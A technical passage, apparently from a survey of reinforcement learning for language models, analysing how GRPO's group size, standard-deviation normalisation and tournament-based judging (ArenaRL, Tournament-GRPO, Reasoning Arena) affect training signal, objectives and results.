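The first term arises because different prompts pull the policy in different directions and the batch contains only some of them. The second is the noise that would remain if the developer knew every prompt's success rate exactly. The third is the extra noise from estimating the success rate from the group, and it shrinks fastest as $G$ grows. In this sense, GRPO with a large group does as well as a method given the true success rates, without training a separate network to predict them.

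If the total number of responses, $N=BG$, is fixed, larger groups mean fewer prompts, so the first term grows and the third shrinks. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the best group size is intermediate and depends on the data and the model, not on training length. Their experiments support this.

With two simplifications, we can see how much the choice matters. Assume that the length of a response's gradient is unrelated to its reward, as Zhou and colleagues do for one of their results, and that single responses have much longer gradients than the average over all of them. The last two terms then combine, and the error becomes

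$$\frac{G}{N}\left(V_{\text{prompt}}+\frac{V_{\text{resp}}}{G-1}\right),\qquad\text{smallest at}\quad G=1+\sqrt{V_{\text{resp}}/V_{\text{prompt}}} .$$

The best group size does not depend on the budget $N$. The table shows how much larger the error is at other sizes, for one case where the best size is 8 and another where it is 64.

| Group size | Extra error if 8 is best | Extra error if 64 is best |
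|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 94% |
| 4 | 8% | 29% |
| 8 | 0% | 11% |
| 16 | 7% | 4% |
| 64 | 78% | 0% |
| 128 | 177% | 1% |

A group of 16 is close to the best size in both cases, and finding the exact best size helps little. On this measure, only very small groups, or very large ones when prompts differ a lot, do much worse.

The theory is weak where silent groups are most common. Zhou and colleagues connect noisy updates to the quality of the final policy by assuming that the gradient is never small while the policy can still improve a lot. Prompts that the policy never solves contribute no gradient, even though it has much to gain on them. The assumption therefore fails once the policy reliably solves all the other prompts, because the gradient is then small while much room for improvement remains.

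### Training with two responses

In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried the smallest possible group, $G=2$. If one response is correct and the other incorrect, their advantages are 1 and −1. Otherwise both are zero. If the policy answers correctly with probability $p$, a correct response is paired with an incorrect one with probability $1-p$, so its average advantage is $1-p$, which equals its true advantage before normalisation. The update resembles DPO on a pair the policy has just generated, without DPO's extra emphasis on pairs the policy ranks wrongly.

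They trained three models with groups of 2 and 16. The table gives the average accuracy of a single answer over five maths benchmarks.

| Model and training data | Before training | G = 2 | G = 16 | Training time, G = 2 / G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 18.1% | 33.4% | 34.3% | 2.1 / 8.5 hours |
| Qwen 7B, MATH | 21.3% | 40.4% | 39.9% | 2.4 / 9.3 hours |
| DS 1.5B, MATH | 33.3% | 42.2% | 43.8% | 7.1 / 38.4 hours |
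| Qwen 1.5B, DAPO-Math subset | 18.1% | 33.9% | 35.9% | 2.1 / 13.3 hours |
| Qwen 7B, DAPO-Math subset | 21.3% | 41.7% | 42.9% | 3.6 / 17.7 hours |

Wu and colleagues report that groups of two reached 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16 in 21% of the time. Measured by improvement over the untrained model, groups of two achieved about 94% of the gain and scored lower in four of the five comparisons, which is still a strong result for an eighth of the responses. In a longer run on MATH, the developer redrew groups of two that gave no training signal, and these runs overtook groups of 16 in less time.

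The proposed explanation is that two answers to the same prompt have much in common, so subtracting one gradient from the other cancels a lot of noise. However, the theorem behind this requires the gradients to be strongly correlated. GRPO weights the two gradients equally, and if they are equally noisy, subtraction reduces the noise only when their correlation is above one half.

### Why the recommended sizes differ

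Zhou and colleagues compared group sizes at the same number of responses, whereas Wu and colleagues kept the number of prompts the same, so their groups of two used 0.15 million responses and their larger groups used 1.2 million. If each batch contained equally many prompts, the updates from groups of two could have had up to 15 times the variance. The groups of two still did almost as well, which suggests that noise didn't limit these runs. Many small steps average out much of the noise, and the extra responses in the larger groups mostly added precision that the training didn't need.

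Other experiments also found that the returns from larger groups diminish quickly. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), GRPO with groups of 8, 12 and 16 finished at 15.6%, 15.3% and 15.4% on a programming benchmark. *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) tested a different group-based method on search tasks, with the same number of training steps at each size. Accuracy was 24.8% with one response, 32.4% with four, 34.2% with eight and 34.9% with 16, so doubling the number of responses from eight to 16 added 0.7 points.

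Difficulty matters at least as much as budget. At a success rate of $p$, a pair has one success and one failure with probability $2p(1-p)$. This probability is between 42% and 50% for success rates from 30% to 70%, and below 18% for success rates under 10%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends groups of two when the success rate is roughly 30% to 70% and larger groups when it is under 10%. The training in *It Takes Two* probably suited small groups, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 47% of a standard set of MATH problems before training.

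Wu and colleagues argue that, for hard prompts, many small groups are at least as likely as a few large ones to find a correct answer, because the policy improves between attempts. That is true if the total number of responses is the same, but the totals differed in their main experiments. Suppose training visits a prompt ten times and its success rate stays at 5%. Groups of two then make 20 attempts and have a 64% chance of at least one success, while groups of 16 make 160 attempts and almost certainly succeed. The DS model's results may reflect this disadvantage of small groups. After training with groups of two, it solved 47% of the problems from AIME 2025, a hard competition, at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 56% after training with groups of 16. The 7B Qwen model trained on MATH showed a smaller difference in the other direction, so the evidence is thin.

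### Spending responses where they help

If easy prompts need few responses and hard ones need many, a fixed group size wastes some responses. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives an example in which two questions each get eight responses. The harder one produces no correct answer, and the easier one gets more responses than it needs. The best allocation may also change over time, because *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports that generating responses uses a major share of training resources and that the early stages bring a disproportionate share of the gains.

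Choosing the group sizes in advance helps only slightly. If 16 responses are divided between one prompt with a 50% success rate and another with a 5% success rate, an even split produces 1.33 mixed groups on average. The best split, six for the easier prompt and ten for the harder one, produces 1.37.

Deciding when to stop sampling as the results come in saves more responses. A developer who stops once a prompt has produced both a right and a wrong answer needs three responses on average, instead of eight, for the prompt with a 50% success rate, but 20 for the prompt with a 5% success rate. Because every prompt ends with a mixed group, this rule also shifts training towards very easy and very hard prompts, as redrawing the same prompt does. The conditional bias that Yang and colleagues describe matters in practice here, and the developer has to correct for the stopping rule or accept the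 shift.

The success rate can also be estimated from outside the group. Zhou and colleagues mention a method by Xu and Ding that generates a single response per prompt, so its reward has to be compared with something other than a group average, such as a running average of the prompt's past rewards. The whole budget can then go to covering more prompts, but the running average falls behind as the policy improves. Under the same simplifications as before, an average that is off by 0.2 adds as much noise as a group of about seven when the success rate is 50%, and as much as a group of about two when it is 5%.

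Shrinkage, a statistical technique, combines the two sources by pulling the group's average towards the long-run one. It is mainly a way to make very small groups usable. Suppose the success rate is 5% and the long-run average is off by 0.1. In a group of eight, estimating the success rate from the other responses adds 14% to the noise, and the best combination reduces that to 9%. In a group of two, it reduces the extra noise from 100% to 17%, about what a group of seven would have without shrinkage.

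Both methods also provide a training signal when every answer in a group gets the same reward. If all eight answers are wrong and the long-run success rate is 5%, each gets a small negative advantage instead of zero. This makes the wrong answers less likely but doesn't identify a better one, so prompts that the policy never solves remain a problem.

### When a reward model gives the scores

Nearly all of this evidence comes from right-or-wrong rewards, and Wu and colleagues leave continuous rewards to future work. A reward model almost never gives two responses exactly the same score, so almost every group provides some training signal. The danger is more that small differences get too much weight, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which makes the advantages equally large whether the scores differ greatly or hardly at all.

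If the rewards of the eight carpet responses are divided by 100, they span only 0.05 points, but A still gets an advantage of 1.41 and the bleach answer −2.12. If the reward model's typical error is 0.5, the ranking of the rescaled group is almost pure noise, yet it moves the policy as far as the original. A group without useful differences has no effect when rewards are right-or-wrong, but with reward-model scores it trains the policy on the reward model's mistakes.

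Groups of two are the extreme case, because they preserve only the order of the two scores. One response gets 1 and the other −1, whether their scores differ by 5 points or 0.01. The success of two-response training on maths is therefore weak evidence that it would work for tone or helpfulness, where many gaps are small and the scores are unreliable.

Raising the small constant that implementations add to the denominator would reduce this problem. Setting it to 0.5, the reward model's typical error, would lower A's advantage from 1.41 to 1.04 in the original group and to 0.04 in the group with almost identical scores.

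## How group size changes the training objective

Dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the order of the scores in a group of two, but in a larger group the distances between scores also matter. Changing $G$ can therefore change which response GRPO favours, and training for longer doesn't remove the difference.

### From winning pairs to average reward

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out what GRPO rewards at the two extremes. With two responses, the higher score gets an advantage of 1 and the lower one −1. If opponents come from the policy itself, response $i$'s expected advantage is

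$$a_i=P(i\text{ scores higher})-P(i\text{ scores lower}).$$

Nash Learning from Human Feedback uses the same pairwise preference. In a very large group, the sample mean and standard deviation settle at the policy's own values, and the expected advantage becomes

$$a_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}[r_i]-\text{average reward}}{\text{standard deviation of rewards}} .$$

These two rules can favor different responses. Suppose response X scores 10 one time in five and 0 otherwise, while Y always scores 1. Y beats X in 80% of comparisons, but X has the higher average score, 2 versus 1. The table shows Y's expected advantage when the policy produces each response half the time. X's expected advantage is the same number with the opposite sign.

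| Group size | Expected advantage of Y | Favoured response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | Y |
| 8 | 0.22 | Y |
| 16 | 0.01 | almost neutral |
| 32 | −0.12 | X |
| Very large | −0.17 | X |

This example is calculated from the advantage formula, not measured in training. Small groups favour Y because many of them contain no score of 10, and in those groups Y beats every X. The share of groups without a 10 falls from 81% at $G=2$ to 43% at $G=8$ and 3% at $G=32$. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that GRPO's departure from the large-group direction shrinks in proportion to $1/G$ once $G$ is large enough.

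The reversal requires scores that vary. If every response always gets the same score, the better of two responses has the higher expected advantage at any group size, and $G$ affects only the size of the gap. But X and Y could also be two kinds of response, such as ambitious rewrites of a program and safe small fixes. Scores can then vary within each kind even if each individual program always gets the same score, so the reversal is still possible.

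To find where training stops, Vojnovic and Yun add GRPO's KL penalty and look for a stationary policy, one that the expected update leaves unchanged. It satisfies

$$\pi_i=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref},i}}{1-a_i/\beta}.$$

This differs from the exponential formula for RLHF because, at a stationary policy, GRPO's penalty has the same gradient as the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the roles of the policy and the reference model. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce each answer and $\beta=0.04$, which the paper cites as the default in Hugging Face's TRL training library. The policy then produces Y 97% of the time at $G=2$, but X 93% of the time in very large groups.

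### A cycle from ordinary scores

Groups of two can also create a cycle when the reward is an ordinary number. Suppose three responses get scores that vary like rolls of three-sided dice, with each face equally likely:

| Response | Possible scores | Average | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | B, with probability 5/9 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | C, with probability 5/9 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | A, with probability 5/9 |

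In very large groups, A, B and C all have an expected advantage of zero, so the policy stays at the reference model. At $G=2$, the expected advantages are $(\pi_B-\pi_C)/9$ for A, $(\pi_C-\pi_A)/9$ for B and $(\pi_A-\pi_B)/9$ for C. If the reference model produces A, B and C 60%, 20% and 20% of the time, the stationary policy at $\beta=0.04$ produces them 39%, 21% and 40% of the time. C gains most of what A loses because C beats A. These figures also come from the formula, not from a trained model.

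GRPO creates this cycle by dividing by the standard deviation, which discards the size of each win, so the cycle doesn't come from a judge who weighs different qualities in different comparisons or from people who disagree. Without the division, it disappears, because every pair of dice has an average margin of zero. Removing the division also puts X ahead of Y in groups of two, because X wins by 9 a fifth of the time and loses by 1 otherwise, an average lead of one point.

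Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, show that comparisons in which one response's gain is the other's loss add a rotating component to the update. The resulting update isn't the gradient of any objective, so no single quantity has to rise during training. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) similarly shows that, under its own way of weighting responses, no general objective exists for finite groups with three or more reward levels, but one can exist for right-or-wrong rewards.

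### The same pairs as DPO

GRPO and DPO both learn from differences between responses. Written as a sum over pairs, with $s_i$ again the gradient of response $i$'s log-probability, GRPO's update for one group is

$$\frac{1}{G^2\,\mathrm{std}(r)}\sum_{i<j}(r_i-r_j)(s_i-s_j).$$

DPO's step on a labelled pair is a positive multiple of $s_w-s_l$, the winner's gradient minus the loser's. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026) prove in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* that, with right-or-wrong rewards and no clipping, the gradients of DPO and GRPO combine the same pairwise differences with positive weights. They use this result to justify training tool-using agents on pairs made of the highest- and lowest-scoring of a few attempts. *When Right Meets Wrong* gives a version of GRPO's pairwise formula that keeps clipping.

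GRPO and DPO weight pairs differently, which can change the direction of the update even when both add up the same differences. With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO gives every right–wrong pair in a group the same weight, while DPO gives more weight to pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. GRPO therefore keeps training on pairs that the policy already separates by a wide margin, though wrong answers appear in fewer groups as the policy improves.

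With graded rewards, the methods are most similar at $G=2$, where GRPO also ignores the size of the score gap. In larger groups, GRPO gives twice the weight to a pair with twice the score gap.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

When rewards are only 0 or 1, GRPO does have an objective at every group size. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that it maximises an increasing function $h_G(p)$ of each prompt's success rate $p$, averaged over prompts. At $G=2$ the function is $p$ itself, because the sign of the difference between two such rewards equals the difference. As $G$ grows, it approaches

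$$h(p)=2\arcsin\sqrt p,\qquad h'(p)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} .$$

The slope of the arcsine function is one divided by the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong reward. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, which turns the gradient of the success rate into the gradient of the arcsine function. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also proves this result, and notes that the result describes the whole population of responses, which a finite group only estimates.

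The slope is steepest near 0 and 1, so improvements on very hard and very easy prompts raise the objective more. The table uses Davis and Recht's formula to show how much a small gain in success rate raises the objective, compared with the same gain on a prompt the policy solves half the time.

| Success rate | G = 2 | G = 8 | G = 64 | Large-group limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or 80% | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
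| 5% or 95% | 1.00 | 1.33 | 2.19 | 2.29 |
| 1% or 99% | 1.00 | 1.41 | 3.40 | 5.03 |

Group size changes how much weight GRPO gives each prompt relative to the others. Suppose a change to the model would raise one prompt's success rate from 5% to 6% but lower another's from 50% to 48%. The change would lower GRPO's objective at $G=2$ or $G=8$ but raise it at $G=64$. Wu and colleagues describe group size as affecting only how well GRPO estimates its contrast between right and wrong answers, but that description holds only within a single prompt.

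GRPO's updates on hard prompts are still shorter than those on medium ones, but dividing by the standard deviation narrows the gap. For the Big-Math problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that, in the large-group limit, prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% supply 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. In their simulated training with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% without it and 17.0% with it.

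Whether this weighting is desirable depends on the developer's aims. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of these functions to the plain success rate. For a single prompt, all the functions have the same optimum, and a model able to solve every prompt would maximise them all. The choice of function matters when improving on one prompt lowers accuracy on another, or when training stops early.

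A KL penalty makes group size matter even for a single prompt. If the reference model answers correctly 5% of the time and $\beta=0.04$, Vojnovic and Yun's formulas give a final error rate of 3.8% at $G=2$ and 0.14% in very large groups. As the policy becomes more consistent, the standard deviation of its rewards shrinks, so dividing by it gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty.

### Dropping the division

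Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call the extra weight on easy and hard prompts a difficulty bias. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For right-or-wrong rewards, its objective is the average success rate, whatever the group size. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) gives the expected update as $(G-1)/G$ times the gradient of that rate, so the group size $G$ changes only the update's length. If the loss includes a KL penalty, the shorter update has the same effect as multiplying the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ by $G/(G-1)$, which doubles $\beta$ for groups of two.

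Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the length of each response. In GRPO, that division spreads a wrong answer's penalty over all its words, so a long wrong answer is penalized less per word than a short one. When used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH problems, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers and kept reasoning performance about the same. Because the experiment removed both the division by length and the division by standard deviation, it doesn't show the effect of removing the second alone.

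Bay and Yearick isolate that change in a simulation. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the quarter of prompts that started out hardest was 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Some of this gap may come from step size, since each update is at most half as long without the division.

*Learning When to Think* (2026) drops the division for a different reason. It gives longer responses slightly lower rewards, to save computation. When every response in a group is correct, the rewards differ only by this small length penalty. The division would magnify those differences, so training would focus on shortening answers instead of solving harder problems.

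### Evidence from trained models

Vojnovic and Yun's formulas describe a policy that has stopped changing, and they ignore clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can move the policy. The formulas from Davis and Recht, and from Bay and Yearick, also ignore clipping, but they apply to the first update after sampling and don't require the policy to have stopped changing. Clipping probably has little effect on where training ends. Gao and colleagues prove that, with small steps and no KL penalty, the expected clipped update leaves a policy unchanged exactly when the unclipped one does. In their simulations, reusing each batch up to eight times moved the final probabilities by a total of at most 0.074.

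Gao and colleagues also report the most direct experiments, using rewards that depend on the rest of the group. In one, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model chose among four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and earned a bonus for differing from the other responses in its group. The reward is highest if the model picks the best option 54% of the time, whatever the group size. The table shows how often the model picks it once GRPO training settles.

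| Group size | No division, predicted | With division, predicted | With division, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| 4 | 87.5% | 68.6% | 69.5% |
| 6 | 81.3% | 81.4% | not tested |
| 8 | 79.2% | 71.3% | 71.7% |

In a group of two, both responses get the same bonus when they differ, so it cancels out of the advantage and the model learns only from quality. In larger groups, an unusual response still raises the others' bonuses, and so raises the mean that its own reward is compared with. GRPO without the division keeps a third of the bonus's proper weight at $G=4$ and three-sevenths at $G=8$, and the share stays below half however large the group is. With the division, the result rises and falls as $G$ grows, so a developer can't assume that a larger group brings the model closer to the intended behaviour.

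They found the same effect on survey questions, where the model had to reproduce the spread of answers in a given country. Every run used 256 responses per step. The squared error was 0.20 before training, 0.49 after training with groups of two, and 0.18 with groups of four or eight. With groups of two, the model nearly always gave the majority answer. A corrected version of GRPO that credits each response with its effect on the whole group's reward reduced the error to about 0.08 at all three sizes.

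These experiments show that group size can change what a real model learns to prefer, but their rewards differ from the fixed scores that a reward model gives. *MO-GRPO* (2025) is closer to the usual case. It trained a model to translate English into Japanese using the sum of two scores, one for translation quality and one for readability. With plain GRPO, increasing the group size from two to four to six raised readability from 0.77 to 0.83 to 0.87, while translation quality fell from 0.67 to 0.65 to 0.64. Normalising each score separately before adding them kept both nearly constant across group sizes.

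That pattern could mean that larger groups changed the objective, or that they optimized the same objective more effectively, gaining readability at the expense of translation quality. Comparing the two scores at equal readability, instead of at the end of training, would help separate these explanations.

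## Tournaments as a source of reward

No program can check a travel plan or a research report, so developers often have a language model score each response in a GRPO group. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents on such tasks in *ArenaRL*. As an agent improves, its answers become more alike, and the judge may score them all between 0.8 and 0.9 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the researchers had the same answer scored repeatedly, its scores varied about as much as the scores of different answers in a group. GRPO divides each score's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so these largely random differences produce advantages as large as those from real differences in quality.

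Suppose the judge's noise has the same variance as the true differences in quality, and both follow bell curves. The higher-scoring response is then actually better 75% of the time. If the noise has three times that variance, the figure falls to 67%.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, found the same problem in image generation and called it "illusory advantage". Scores kept rising during training while the images got worse. Training with one scoring model produced oversaturated images, and training with another produced unnaturally dark ones. Instead of using these scores, the researchers had a judge compare every pair of the eight images generated for a prompt. Each image's reward was the share of comparisons it won.

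On a benchmark of 600 prompts, the image model scored 61.3 before training, 63.6 after training on the best of the separate scorers, and 69.5 after training on win rates. Training on win rates also gave better results on three measures of image quality that no method had trained on. But the pairwise judge was a different model from the separate scorers, so some of the gain may come from a better judge.

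One clear advantage of side-by-side judging is that if the judge happens to be lenient, both responses benefit and the leniency cancels out of the comparison.

### Five formats and their costs

A round-robin of eight responses takes 28 matches, and the judge must read two long reports in each. ArenaRL runs every match twice, with the responses in opposite orders, so the round-robin takes 56 calls to the judge. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried four formats with fewer matches: a knockout (single elimination), a three-round Swiss tournament, comparison with one anchor, and double elimination. With one anchor, the judge compares a single response with each of the other seven, so the comparison graph is a star. In double elimination, a response is out after two losses, so the tournament takes 14 matches if the final is a single match.

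Luck strongly affects the results of the short formats. Suppose response A beats every rival 75% of the time and the other seven are evenly matched. A wins three rounds in a row only 0.75³ = 42% of the time. The table gives A's chance of finishing first in each format, and its chance of finishing in the worse half of the group, where training would make the model less likely to produce A. Draws and tie-breaks are random. In the first row, the anchor is one of the other seven responses.

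| Format | Matches | A finishes first | Training pushes A down |
|---|---|---|---|
| One anchor (wins only) | 7 | 21% | 29% |
| Single elimination | 7 | 42% | 25% |
| Swiss, three rounds | 12 | 42% | 16% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 51% | 16% |
| Round-robin | 28 | 53% | 7% |

The Swiss format is no better than a bracket at finding the winner, because exactly one of eight players wins all three rounds. Its extra matches help rank the other seven, which matters for GRPO because every response in the group gets an advantage. The round-robin is only slightly better than double elimination at finding A, but it is much less likely to punish A by mistake.

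Some of these rankings are wrong even with a perfect judge. *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system* (2026) notes that three Swiss rounds without upsets get the first and last of eight players right but not the middle. In a randomly drawn bracket, the two best responses land in the same half 43% of the time, and when they do, the second best can't reach the final. Organisers avoid this by seeding, which uses a rough ranking to keep the strongest players apart. Seeding doesn't protect A from an upset, though, because A still has to win three matches in a row.

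### ArenaRL's comparison

Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on travel planning with each format, using groups of eight. Two language models compared its plans with reference plans from strong commercial models. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen model won 16.4% of these comparisons.

| Format | Matches | Starting order | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One anchor | 7 | none needed | 27.8% |
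| Swiss | 12 | no prior ranking | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | random | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | from anchor matches | 32.5% |
| Round-robin | 28 | none needed | 32.9% |

The seeded bracket first compares seven responses with an anchor, the response the model writes when it always picks its most probable next word. It then uses the resulting scores to arrange the bracket. Including the anchor comparisons, it needs as many matches as double elimination. On these figures, it gets nearly all the benefit of a round-robin with half the matches, and the researchers chose it for their main experiments.

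The table doesn't show whether single elimination did better because of its format or its seeding. Only single elimination used seeds from the anchor, and the table has no unseeded version to compare it with. A seeded Swiss tournament might have done just as well.

The lead also comes almost entirely from one of the five kinds of task. On searching for nearby places, the seeded bracket had a win rate of 69.9% and the round-robin 66.3%, compared with 43.0% for Swiss and 41.3% for the anchor format. On the other four kinds, all four formats average between 23.2% and 24.6%, with the seeded bracket lowest. Each kind has 50 test queries, so one lucky training run on one task could produce most of the ranking.

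ArenaRL's main result, a 41.8% win rate, is well above anything in the table because the main experiment used groups of 16. In a separate test of group size, the win rate rose with each increase, from 20.8% with groups of two to 41.8% with groups of 16. The researchers suggest that a larger group is more likely to contain an excellent plan to learn from. But the larger groups also supplied more training data. With eight groups per training step, moving from eight to 16 responses per group raises the total from 64 to 128 responses and the number of matches per group from 14 to 30.

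Ordinary GRPO with separate scores finished at 16.4%, no better than before training. Tournaments did much better, but their judge read the agent's reasoning and tool use as well as its answer, while the separate scorer read only the answer. A fairer test would give both judges the whole record.

### Repeating the knockout

Developers can reduce the role of luck in a knockout tournament by running it several times. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that writes research reports. The model wrote eight reports for each query, and a 72-billion-parameter judge ran up to eight knockout tournaments among them, each with a new random draw. A report's reward was the total number of rounds it won across the tournaments. In a second version, the judge read four reports at a time and advanced two to the next round.

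The table gives scores on Deep Research Bench, a set of research tasks, after one and two passes through the training data.

| Repeats | Pairs, first pass | Pairs, second pass | Fours, first pass | Fours, second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.40 | 50.20 | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| 2 | 51.01 | 52.96 | 49.99 | 53.64 |
| 3 | 52.28 | 47.81 | 42.60 | 46.04 |
| 4 | 46.33 | 55.04 | 49.90 | 50.32 |
| 8 | 46.98 | 53.84 | 41.17 | 55.09 |
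| *Every pair compared once* | *46.25* | *50.57* | | |

The best tournament reached 55.09 after two passes, compared with 50.57 for comparing every pair. Scores vary erratically with the number of repeats, though they should rise steadily if repeats only averaged out luck. With groups of four, the first-pass score is 49.90 at four repeats and 41.17 at eight, and the eight-repeat setting then goes from worst to best over the next 500 training steps. Three repeats is the worst choice in both second-pass columns, and there is no obvious reason why it should be worse than both two and four.

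Yang and colleagues attribute some of these differences to the stage of training. They suggest that clear-cut contests between two reports remove the obviously bad ones early on, while groups of four suit the later stage, when most reports are decent. That may be part of it, but chance looks like a simpler explanation for much of the pattern, because each figure comes from a single training run. The final scoring adds little variation. When the researchers scored some of the same trained models three times with another judge, the results varied by only about 0.1.

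The ten tournament runs average 51.8 after two passes, with a standard deviation of 3.1. If all ten settings were equally good and their scores varied this much by chance, the best would typically score about 56.6, which is higher than the best actual score. So the best run's 4.5-point lead over comparing every pair is about what selecting the highest of ten scores would produce by chance, and the average lead of 1.2 points is a fairer comparison. With this much noise, a researcher would need nearly 40 runs of each method for an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point difference, and one run took at least 1,696 GPU-hours.

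The advantage of tournaments over separate scoring looks firmer. Tournaments beat both tested versions of ordinary GRPO at every number of repeats, with a smaller policy and again with a different judge. A judge not used in training also preferred all four of the tournament models it scored to the model trained on every pair. One exception in the main results is GDPO, which scores each report separately on several criteria. It reached 50.71 after two passes, slightly more than comparing every pair.

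Repeated knockouts also don't aim at the same reward as a round-robin. If a response beats each opponent with probability $p$, its expected number of wins in a three-round knockout is

$$p+p^2+p^3,$$

which is 1.73 for a 75% response, 0.88 for a 50% response and 0.33 for a 25% response. The strong response is 0.86 above the average one, and the weak response only 0.55 below it. In a round-robin, the two gaps are equal. More repeats bring a response's average closer to the knockout reward, which favours the top of the group, and never to its plain win rate. This difference may help or hurt training, but it means that the two methods differ in more than cost.

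Using a knockout instead of comparing every pair reduced training time by less than it reduced the number of matches. Training took about 60 hours with the knockout and 89 with every pair compared. Training with separate scores took 11 hours, even though separate scoring takes eight calls to the judge and one knockout takes seven. Each match involves reading two long reports, and later rounds have to wait for earlier ones.

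### Fitting scores to an unfinished tournament

Another way to reduce the number of matches is to play only some of them and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the results. Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorRank*, rank joke-writing models this way. They use running scores to decide which models to compare next, then discard those scores and fit the final ranking to all the results at once. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies the same two steps to coding agents. For eight attempts with the same outcome, it runs five Swiss-style rounds, which takes 20 matches instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair, and then fits the scores.

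*Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses tournaments to get a training signal from groups whose eight answers are all right or all wrong. In these groups, a judge compares the reasoning behind the answers. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, training uses correctness as usual.

The responses finish at different times, so the tournament starts before the last one is ready. Each new response is matched against the current best, median and worst of those already finished. The second response to finish can only be matched against one other and the third against two, so eight responses need at most 1 + 2 + 5 × 3 = 18 matches.

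Raw win rates would mislead here because the responses face different opponents. A response that wins two of its three matches and loses only to the best response has the same win rate as a mediocre one that beats two poor responses and then loses. The Bradley–Terry model accounts for opponents' strength. The researchers add a small penalty on large scores to keep the fitted scores finite, then rescale them to run from 0 to 1.

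They trained an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model and averaged its results over six tests of mathematics, science and programming:

| Reward for silent groups | Judge calls per silent group | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (the group is discarded) | 0 | 46.3 |
| Separate scores | 8 | 51.3 |
| Round-robin | 28 | 53.5 |
| Live tournament | up to 18 | 53.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from using the silent groups at all. Scoring their answers separately adds 5.0 points, and switching from scores to a round-robin adds another 2.2. The live tournament adds a further 0.4, which is too small to show that fewer matches are better but suggests that skipping ten of them does little harm. Running a round-robin on every group, including those with both right and wrong answers, gave 51.6, so replacing a reliable check with a judge's opinion seems to hurt performance.

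Training also needed about half as many generated responses per step, because it no longer discarded groups in which correctness rewards gave no learning signal. However, the main judge had 685 billion parameters, so some of the gain may come from the smaller model learning from a much stronger one. Training with each of two smaller judges also gave better results than training on correctness alone.

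Tournaments risk reinforcing wrong answers when every answer in a group is wrong. Advantages within a group average zero, so if the judge ranks eight wrong answers, training makes the ones ranked highest more likely. Zhou and colleagues found that their judge preferred structured attempts to unsupported guesses, and such attempts are probably worth encouraging. But the same procedure would reward a wrong answer that merely looked well argued.

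*WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) compares tournament schedules in which the candidates are programs that reward a simulated robot or game character. The system writes the programs, trains an agent with each one, and has a vision-language model judge recordings of the agents' behaviour. The schedules, tested with ten candidates, were a round-robin, a Swiss tournament of up to five rounds, and "king of the hill", in which each challenger plays the current champion.

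| Format | Matches for ten candidates | Judging cost |
|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 45 | $15.40 |
| Swiss | up to 25 | $8.48 |
| King of the hill | 9 | $2.97 |

Late in training, Swiss and round-robin picked the same top three. The results of king of the hill depended on the order in which candidates played. It also used more resources overall, because it needed six rounds of assessment before the system stopped, compared with two for Swiss. In the full runs, Swiss led to better agents than round-robin. Because the two formats had agreed on the top three, Triantafyllidis and colleagues don't claim that Swiss ranks more accurately. They attribute the better agents to the different paths that the runs took afterwards.

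### What ranks leave out

Most of these methods discard information about how much better one response is than another, and ArenaRL discards all of it. It converts each response's rank into the fraction of the group it beat, then standardises those fractions. Eight ranked responses therefore always get the same eight advantages, evenly spaced from +1.53 to −1.53, however much they differ in quality.

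For the carpet responses, with the rewards used earlier, the two kinds of advantage are:

| Response | Reward | Advantage from scores | Advantage from ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.41 | 1.53 |
| B | 1 | 0.71 | 1.09 |
| C | 1 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| E | 0 | 0 | −0.22 |
| F | 0 | 0 | −0.65 |
| G | −1 | −0.71 | −1.09 |
| H (bleach) | −3 | −2.12 | −1.53 |

Ranking reduces the penalty for the bleach answer, which is far worse than the rest. It also gives different rewards to D, E and F, which are equally good, so the judge's arbitrary ordering determines which of them training makes more likely.

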